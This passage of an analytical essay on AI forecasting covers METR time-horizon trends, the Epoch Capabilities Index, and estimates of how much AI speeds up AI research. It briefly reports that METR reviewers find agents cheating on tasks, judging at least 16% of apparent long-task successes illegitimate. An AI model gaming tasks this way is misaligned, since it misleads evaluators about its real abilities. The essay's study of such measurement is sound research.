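| 1.78 | 1.37 | 1.35 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.4 |

The two columns are almost the same at an uplift of 1.78 but very different at 100, so nobody can settle the dispute by looking at companies with modest uplifts. With a lower elasticity, extra labor also matters less as the total grows, so a feedback loop could sustain itself for several rounds and then fade.

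Factories may be a poor guide to AI research. A factory worker can't stamp out a car door without a machine, but a cleverer researcher can learn more from a small experiment, catch a bug before an expensive run, or abandon a bad idea without testing it. A cap of 6.4 also seems low if "unlimited" labor means millions of researchers better than any alive today. The best reply to these objections is that some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at close to full size, and the largest models keep growing.

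In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labor and compute replaced each other easily. In a second model, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments that matter, they hardly replaced each other at all. Data on four companies over ten years can't show which model is right, so a forecaster who is confident in either result must be relying on something else.

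### What one link can do to a forecast

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The group said a significant part of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

Early speed-ups have a large effect because they apply to all the remaining work. If a milestone is eight years away at the old pace, an average speed-up of 1.2 times shortens the wait to 6.7 years, and an average of 2 times shortens it to 4. That 2.7-year difference is larger than Kokotajlo's April 2026 update of a year and a half, and it depends on a number that nobody had measured well in 2025.

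## Reading capability trends without extrapolating too far

The last example assumed that a milestone was eight years away at the old pace. To estimate the actual figure, forecasters usually take a measure of AI ability that has grown steadily, choose the level at which AI would reach the milestone, and extend the trend to that level. They most often use METR's time horizon. Two people who accept all of METR's data points can still make forecasts that differ by years.

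### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to complete software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes what happens next. An AI agent attempts each task six times, a program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. METR then fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length. In simplified form,

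chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h.

In spring 2026, the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which summarizes a METR report on frontier risks. Those figures imply b is two-thirds. The curve then gives the models a 31% chance at a task that takes a person 40 hours, so their chance of success falls gradually past 12 hours. It also implies a 99% horizon of about 44 seconds, but that figure shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one.

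A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, not to how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Debugging a complex system can be a long task when each fix exposes a new fault.

### Why the doubling time fell from seven months to four

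When METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure in March, the longest time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By the end of that year, the tasks were becoming too easy for the models. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Retesting mostly the same models on the larger suite gave a noticeably different trend.

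| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row stayed the same partly because METR reused its old estimates for pre-2023 models. The line became steeper in the other rows because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new figure of 131 days is within the old estimate's margin of error, so the revision is weaker evidence of faster progress than it looks.

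The choice of starting year matters even more than the choice of tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that doubling every 3.5 months multiplies the horizon by about 10 each year, compared with 3.3 at the original seven-month pace. It also describes a scenario in which growth returns to that slower pace by the end of 2026.

Some of the speed-up could come from measuring tasks by how long they take humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed results from 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time added almost nothing to the difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed this range between GPT-4, at under 4 minutes in METR's January figures,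 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, so a trend line that starts in 2023 would look steep for that reason alone.

But progress didn't slow after the easy stretch. Time horizons rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months.

By then METR was running out of tasks that could distinguish between strong models. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model solves nearly every task, the few it fails determine its estimated time horizon. As of January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks and used estimates of how long people would take on the rest.

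METR published its next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

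A working week is about 40 hours. Going from 12 hours in February to 40 in September takes 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months, so the slowdown had not started.

Ajeya Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours, which was too low, though it gave a 20% chance of 40 hours or more. Cotra's revised guess on Planned Obsolescence, made after Opus 4.6, was over 100 hours, well above anything reported by late November. The revised guess could still prove right, since METR often takes weeks to test a new model and skips some. So far, though, the January forecast, corrected for a four-month doubling time, has been more accurate.

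### Turning a trend into a date

The arithmetic of extrapolation takes one line:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings. If Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours in April 2026 and the target is a working year of 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings. That would take 28 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 49 months if it doubles every seven. The table shows the same calculation for other targets.

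| Target | Doublings needed | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | August 2028 | May 2030 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | February 2029 | April 2031 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | May 2030 | June 2033 |

All eight dates start from the same measurement. Changing only the target moves the date by three years at the faster pace and five at the slower one.

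There is no agreed way to choose a time horizon. Few people ever do a 2,000-hour task in METR's sense. Most jobs consist of much shorter pieces, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to do nearly all of them. But human engineers may stay employed because of the work that nobody can split up, such as deciding what a large program should do. Lifland and colleagues conceded in August that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder (AC).

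Uncertainty about the current horizon has a smaller but still meaningful effect. METR's range of 5 to 61 hours for the best public models in the spring spans 3.6 doublings, or 14 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

Recalculating from the November figures barely changes the result. From 40 hours in September 2026, a working year is 5.6 doublings away. At four months per doubling, the trend reaches it in August 2028, the same month as before. Anyone who was already using the four-month trend had no reason to change the date.

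### How much of the April update was data

Daniel Kokotajlo's April 2026 update changed both the doubling time and the target, and the formula gives a rough estimate of each change's effect. Kokotajlo and colleagues set the target for AC as an 80% horizon, which Kokotajlo cut from three working years to one. The best public models had an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, so the original three-year target was 12 doublings away.

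At Kokotajlo's old doubling time of 5.5 months, the wait would be 66 months. At the new doubling time of four months, it would be 48. Lowering the target to one year removes 1.6 doublings, which shortens the wait by about six more months. If the target is lowered first, that step saves nearly nine months and the faster doubling saves less. These waits end later than Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median because the AI Futures Project's model also allows for AI speeding up its own development. But as a rough guide to proportions, the lower target accounts for between a quarter and a little over a third of the change.

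The lower target was based on impression, while the faster doubling time was based on data, much of it old. METR's change of tasks alone had cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3, and the group listed the new trend among its reasons for the update. The update was legitimate if the new tasks were better, but it mostly corrected the group's view of 2023 to 2025. Results from new models then confirmed that the faster pace was continuing.

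There is also a risk of counting Opus 4.6 twice, once as a point on the trend and once as a reason to lower the target. Using it both ways is fair only if the model was more useful than Kokotajlo would have expected from its 12-hour horizon, which could well be true. To make such a claim checkable, a forecaster could write down in advance what a model with a 50-hour horizon should be able to do for a software team, and lower the target only if the model does more.

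Eli Lifland's forecast suggests that most of the April change would have happened without the impression. Lifland's AC median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, about as far as Kokotajlo's, and the group reported no cut in Lifland's target. The comparison isn't exact, because a faster pace saves more time when the milestone is further away.

By August the group no longer relied on time horizons alone. It combined them with estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. The three methods gave similar dates for AC. The forecasters still disagreed. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030.

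### Where the extrapolation could fail

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a program that can check the answer, and agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. If the horizon on messy work is always a tenth of the measured one, a forecast can correct for this by adding 13 months, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings at four months each. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields at very different levels, which is consistent with a constant gap between the two horizons. A widening gap would be much more serious, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the gap is widening.

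METR's November report included direct tests of models' judgment. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers rated none of the evaluations clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap in the kind of skill needed to choose a research direction. Forecasters need to see how later models do on the same tests to estimate when the gap will close.

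Companies also train their models on tasks like METR's. *How to game the METR plot* notes that many tasks in the range that then mattered were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning problems, which OpenAI had openly targeted. That range had only 14 tasks, so one or two more successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. Training on similar tasks matters less for AC, which concerns software, than for AI that beats top experts at everything, because a company that trains its models to write better software is getting closer to automating software engineering.

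The human times are another weakness. METR's professionals start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the code would be faster. An AI with a 16-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in two days. The choice of people also affects comparisons between benchmarks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses estimated times for a typical AI researcher without AI help, while METR let people use language models on some of its tasks, which made them faster and would have lowered the measured horizons.

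Other errors in the human completion times push the estimates up or down. METR averages only successful human attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failures raises AI horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about five months of progress if horizons double every four months. None of the variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but the analysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the trend.

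Many users also need more than a 50% success rate. By Metavert's figures, a model's horizon at 80% success is between a quarter and a tenth of its horizon at 50%, or two to just over three doublings shorter. METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so requiring 80% success delays a milestone by 8 to 13 months if horizons double every four months.

Letting an agent retry a task helps less than its average success rate suggests. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, three attempts would raise its overall success rate from 50% to 63%, compared with 88% if every task had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt. Someone also has to recognize which attempt succeeded, and METR's reviewers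 judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate.

Longer horizons would be less impressive if companies were achieving them by using ever more computing power. Redwood Research found evidence against this: AI's cost stayed near 3% of the human cost for the models it covered. At that rate, a task that takes a person a year would cost about as much as 60 hours of that person's pay. The percentage may be higher for later models, since Todd cites evidence that Mythos costs about five times as much as earlier models. Even 15% would be cheap, but a trend that depends on rising spending per task could slow when chips run short. Comparing models at a fixed cost per hour of human work would show how much of the growth would continue without that rise in spending.

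Most of these problems would make AGI arrive later than the line suggests, but the line could also bend upward. An AI that can plan and correct its own mistakes for several weeks may need no new skill to continue for several months, in which case each doubling would come sooner than the last. One reader of Todd's article replied that being able to finish a feature in a few weeks doesn't make junior programmers ready to guide a million-line project for years.

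If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows from 16 hours to a working year in 21 months, instead of the 28 months it would take if every doubling took four months. Reaching three working years takes only three months more, and the horizon becomes infinite 40 months from the start. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, reaching a working year takes 38 months.

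METR found that a steady exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than one that accelerates to infinity. The data since then can't settle which curve is right, because after four doublings the accelerating curve is only about two months ahead of the steady one, and errors in the human completion times alone could account for a five-month difference. So choosing between the curves is mostly a judgment about how skills develop, and forecasters should present it as one.

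### Jumps and slopes on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) covers a wider range of abilities than time horizons do. It combines many benchmarks into one score, although different models have been tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI uses results from models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is, then places every model on the same scale. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, and Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

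*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. Ten points near 130 on this scale may be a smaller or larger improvement than ten points near 170, so a straight line doesn't prove that progress is steady. The line can still serve as a baseline for deciding whether a new model is a surprise.

When a model scores above the trend, a forecaster needs to know whether the trend line has shifted up once or become steeper. The table shows how far above the old trend the best models would be in three cases. The size of each change is made up.

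| What happened | At first | Six months later | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-off jump | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| A jump that borrowed from later progress | 5 points | 2 points | 0 points |
| The slope doubled | 0 points | 7 points | 14 points |

A lasting jump of five points brings every later milestone about four months closer, while doubling the slope halves the remaining wait. But the jump looks more dramatic on the day of release, when a steeper slope can't be seen yet. A single impressive model is therefore poor evidence that progress has sped up.

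Mythos raised this question in spring 2026. Todd wrote that it represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Outside estimates put it at about 161 on Epoch AI's version, which was roughly on trend. A reader pointed out that both results used the same Anthropic data, but the Epoch version also compared Mythos with other companies' models. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so Mythos could improve sharply on the company's earlier models while the industry's best score stayed on trend.

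Todd thought two explanations were most plausible. One was catching up, or simple luck, and the other was an unusually large increase in training compute, since the higher price suggested a model about five times the size of its predecessor. Neither would make progress permanently faster. Todd thought it less likely that models were learning general skills for long tasks, or that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's research, but didn't rule out either. Todd also listed things to watch next, including whether the next one or two big releases would be above the ECI trend.

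Later record scores were above the old trend. If Mythos scored 161 in April, a rise of 14 points a year would give 167 in September and 169 in early November. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 in September, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The gap grew from about two points to five, as it would if the trend had become steeper. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a week later, which makes it less likely that one company's unusually large training run explains the result.

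That is real but limited evidence. The rise from April to November is about 22 points a year, but the starting score is an outsider's estimate, and the two November models date from almost the same time. Scores over the next year should distinguish the possibilities fairly well. The best score would rise from 174 to about 188 by November 2027 if Fable 5.2 was a one-off jump and progress returned to its old pace, and to about 196 if the faster pace continued.

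It also matters which abilities are improving faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can train models more easily. It found none on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models attempt without outside tools, though it had too little early data to be sure. Given this pattern, a forecaster could reasonably move an AC date more than a date for AI that outperforms experts at everything.

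The trend can't show why progress is faster. Bigger training runs, more practice on checkable tasks and AI-assisted research would all make it steeper, but the effect of bigger training runs would fade if companies ran short of chips or money. According to EconoTimes's *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR tried to separate these causes at Anthropic and estimated that scores on the company's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

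## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance. That can be right only if Anthropic's labor uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's own work, is large. Estimates of labor uplift published in 2026 range from 1.04 to 12.

Much of that range comes from differences in method. Randomized trials are the strongest, because chance decides who gets AI, so nothing else should differ between the groups. Counts of code are objective, but a company's code can grow for many reasons and some of it may be useless. Surveys are weaker still, since people have to imagine how their work would have gone without AI. Asking people what they would give up to keep AI probably gets more careful answers than asking for a multiplier.

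### Randomized trials

The best-known trial found that AI slowed developers down. Between February and June 2025, METR paid 16 experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects. The developers described each task in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

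The slowdown result is out of date, because it involved early-2025 models and came partly from inexperience with the tools. The developers' misjudgment is still relevant, because most later figures come from asking people. But it doesn't give a correction factor for those figures, since nobody knows whether the error stays the same as AI improves. The developers overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.4, and dividing a claimed 12-fold speedup by 1.4 would still leave more than 8.

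METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, an uplift of about 1.2, and the new developers 4% less time, an uplift of 1.04. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown.

METR thinks the true uplift was higher than measured because the study lacked the people and tasks that gained most from AI. Some developers would no longer do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand.

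Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours by hand. With AI, two take 2 hours each and the other eight take 18 hours each. The total falls from 200 hours to 148, a saving of 26%. If the developer withholds those two tasks from the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

Coding agents also made working time hard to measure, since developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. One developer completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that recent models speed developers up, but this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

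METR's next design avoids most of these problems. METR published a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, on 30 November 2026. It gave all participants the same task and randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster, and METR counted only the time they spent actively working. People with Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

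No one could hold back tasks, and no one had to work without AI. Because everyone used AI, the pilot can't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI. For example, Fable 5 made people about 2.2 times as fast at this task if Opus 4.6 made them 1.2 times as fast, but 3.6 times as fast if Opus 4.6 made them twice as fast.

The 1.8 figure also depends on how steadily people improved the script. Optimization often brings large gains early and small ones later. If the Opus 4.6 group had stopped making progress after five hours, matching its final result in 4.4 hours would be a speed-up of only 1.14. The task also suits AI well because the model can try a change, time the script and try again, whereas choosing which experiment is worth running doesn't provide such quick feedback.

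### Counting code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa of METR (2026) argues that this implies a labor uplift of more than 2 but well below 8.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and the rest on work such as planning, thinking and writing. If every project still needed the same mix of the two, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, so it could only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase means that researchers now write much more code for each hour of other work. Kwa assumes they do this because the extra code is worth their time. In the simplest version of the model,

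labor uplift = M^β

where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. With M at 8 and β at one half, the uplift is √8, or 2.83, compared with the 1.78 that Amdahl's law gives when coding is eight times *faster* and the mix of work stays fixed.

Kwa then varies the elasticity of substitution between code and other work.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Labor uplift |
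|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (easy to replace) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which leaves them plenty of time for everything else. If it substitutes well, a modest speed-up is enough to produce the same increase, because researchers spend most of the week coding. The two effects cancel almost exactly because 8 is close to e², about 7.4. They would cancel less well for a much larger or smaller increase in code.

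The result is more sensitive to β, which Kwa sets at one half but considers substantially uncertain. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%.

AI also speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes are serious, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. Ten of the developers in METR's first trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Taking a middle value, Kwa reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4, which lowers the uplift to about 2.

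More seriously, the extra code may not be worth much. Kwa describes METR staff redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check, something they would never have done by hand. Researchers may also write more code because coding has become fun. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of what it does is nearly worthless, useful code output increases 2.7-fold and the uplift is about 1.6.

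Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain the recent growth. Anthropic's code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was probably writing most of it. It then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times the old level within two quarters, and Kwa doubts that the newer models are much wordier. AI may also help with work other than coding, and a speed-up of 1.3 times there would raise the basic estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. I think 2.5 is a reasonable estimate for mid-2026, but a value below 2 is still possible, because code that researchers find worth writing may do little for research.

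OpenAI is similarly cautious about its own figures. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it reported that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics".

### Asking people for a multiplier

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. METR asked about value in three different ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

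A researcher could honestly report either a large or a small speedup for the same week. For example, they might spend 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work that AI doesn't speed up, and the other four using AI to build dashboards and small tools that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 116 hours, so the researcher can truthfully report being 2.9 times as fast. But if the tools are only as useful as eight hours of ordinary work, the week produced as much value as 44 hours of ordinary work, a gain of 10%.

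Even the value figures may be too high. Seven people gave answers of at least 10 on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. The sample also wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied and many other respondents came from its staff's own networks.

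Anthropic's staff have given much larger figures. Todd reports a median answer of 2x for Opus 4.6 in February and a geometric mean of 4x for Claude Mythos. By October the figure was 12x, in informal Slack polls where staff used emoji reactions to show how much the latest model had sped up their own work.

According to Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), METR treated the polls as very loose evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have little to compare the polls with. The poll question seems to have been about speed, which drew the larger answers in METR's survey. Staff who like the latest model may also be the most likely to react to a message about it.

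METR had already criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic staff. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited that survey to support its argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR said the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the framing was poor and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but on the basis of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

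In that case, Anthropic used a survey to show that AI's effect was *small*. Fewer than 20 people answered its surveys for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If 10% of the staff thought a model could do something alarming, a random sample of 19 would include none of them about 14% of the time. Anyone who found that survey too weak to be reassuring should be just as reluctant to treat an emoji poll as alarming.

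### Asking what people would give up

Tadepalli had earlier used a labor uplift of 7, meaning that AI makes every researcher seven times as fast, to explain how AI could account for most of Anthropic's acceleration. But an uplift that large implies that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best AI models. Tadepalli suspects that few people at Anthropic would agree, and came to think the figure was absurd.

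These percentages follow from two assumptions. One is Greenblatt's formula for software progress, with its exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. The other is that labor grows only with the square root of headcount, since extra people help less than extra speed. For an uplift of U, the break-even points are then

share of researchers kept = 1 / U²

share of compute kept = 1 / U^(0.55/0.45)

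If U is 7, a company would break even if it kept about 2% (1/49) of its researchers or 9% of its compute. The same formulas give the losses for other levels of uplift.

| Labor uplift | Loss of researchers that would cancel it | Loss of experiment compute that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 41% | 27% |
| 2 | 75% | 57% |
| 4 | 94% | 82% |
| 7 | 98% | 91% |
| 12 | 99.3% | 95% |

OpenAI asked its researchers almost exactly this question and reported the results in a November follow-up to its September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. Running the formulas in reverse gives an uplift of 1.34 from the compute answer and 1.29 from the headcount answer.

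The two estimates agree closely, which is mildly reassuring, though people may have picked similar numbers for similar questions. Changing the assumptions does little to support the larger figures. If headcount mattered as much as speed, so that losing 40% of the team meant losing 40% of its labor, the headcount answer would imply an uplift of 1.7. If labor and compute were harder to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, the compute answer would imply 1.4. An uplift of 7 would then be worth 71% of a company's compute instead of 91%, which is still far more than OpenAI's researchers would give up.

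The best defense of the Anthropic figures is that OpenAI's question compares new AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful. If GPT-5.2 gave an uplift of 1.5, the total would be about 2. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it. For the total to reach 7, GPT-5.2 alone would have had to give an uplift of more than 5.

Anthropic may also have had better internal models than OpenAI, or used them more. A median also doesn't reflect large gains by a few people. If one researcher in ten became ten times as fast and the others became 1.3 times as fast, the median would be 1.3 but the average would be about 2.2. People may also find it unpleasant to trade away colleagues, so they may name a smaller number than they would if they thought only about research output. On the other hand, those who imagined losing the *least* productive 40% of the team would be giving up less than 40% of its work, so their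 answer would imply an even smaller uplift.

The wording probably matters too. Tadepalli doubts that someone who reports being 12 times as productive would be willing to say "1,100% more productive". Tadepalli also admits to being tempted to report a fivefold uplift after writing a review of METR's report in eight hours that would otherwise have taken a full working week, but that was one burst of work that suited AI.

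Anthropic could easily test much of this by putting OpenAI's question to the staff who answered the Slack polls. If they would give up 99% of their colleagues, the disagreement comes from differences between the companies, whereas an answer of 40% would mean it comes from differences between the questions.

For now, the trade-off answers deserve more weight than the polls. If the best models of winter 2025–26 gave an uplift of 1.2 to 1.5, the OpenAI answers would imply a total of 1.6 to 2, and METR's pilot would imply 2.2 to 2.7 on its single task. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is also in this region. An uplift between 1.5 and 3 fits nearly all of the evidence except the polls of Anthropic's staff, which are the only evidence that fits a figure of 12.

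### Extrapolating the uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began using uplift to forecast the Automated Coder (AC). Lifland and colleagues considered only coding uplift, which excludes the rest of a researcher's work. They assumed that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 makes sense because an uplift of 1 means that AI isn't helping. The formula for extrapolating time horizons then gives the time until the AC arrives, with (uplift − 1) in place of the horizon.

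Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift minus 1. That difference has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

A big advantage of this method over extrapolating time horizons is that the forecast date depends much less on the choice of target. Raising the target uplift from 20 to 32, the figure in the AI Futures Project's full model, would delay AC by less than four months, while the choice of target can move a time-horizon forecast by years. The current uplift and the doubling time matter much more than the target.

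| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | May 2028 | February 2029 | August 2030 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | May 2028 |

Kokotajlo reached the current figure of 2 by weighing several sources. METR's second trial suggested a lower bound of about 1.04, Anthropic's staff had reported 4, and Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labor as a whole.

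The doubling time relied more on Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That is a doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate, but argue this wouldn't affect the growth rate much unless the exaggeration was growing. It may well be growing, because the gap between speed and value widens as agents get better at tasks nobody would have done by hand, and Kwa thinks badly chosen work becomes a bigger problem as uplift rises. Subtracting 1 also makes the result depend heavily on small early figures. The doubling time would be 1.4 months if the first survey figure had been 1.1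 instead of 1.25, and 2.7 months if it had been 1.5.

Applying the same formula to other evidence gives very different growth rates. The code figures below use Kwa's simple model, with researchers spending half their time on coding.

| Evidence | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, April to October 2026 (from 4 to 12) | 3.2 months |
| Anthropic's code output, late 2025 to spring 2026 | 3.6 months |
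| The last quarter of that period alone | 8 months |
| METR's survey, March 2025 to March 2026 (from 1.3 to 2) | 7 months |
| The same respondents' forecast for March 2027 (2.5) | 20 months |

Most of these series measure all work, not just coding, and several rely on people's memories or guesses. Still, the slower rates come from the more carefully worded survey. Kokotajlo's 5 months is a reasonable compromise, but nobody has measured it, and a forecaster who used 8 months instead would predict AC more than a year later.

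The October polls also imply a prediction that people can check soon. If the true coding uplift were 12, AC would be less than one doubling away and, at 5 months per doubling, would arrive around February 2027. If Anthropic still badly needs its human engineers next summer, the polls were measuring something other than the true coding uplift.

### What a decisive study would look like

A LessWrong post, *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes timing people as they use the latest AI to do a fixed set of about 50 tasks, and repeating this whenever a new model comes out. One example is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, which might take a programmer 80 hours without AI. If each task took an hour with AI, testing a model would cost around $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much if experts in AI research did the tasks.

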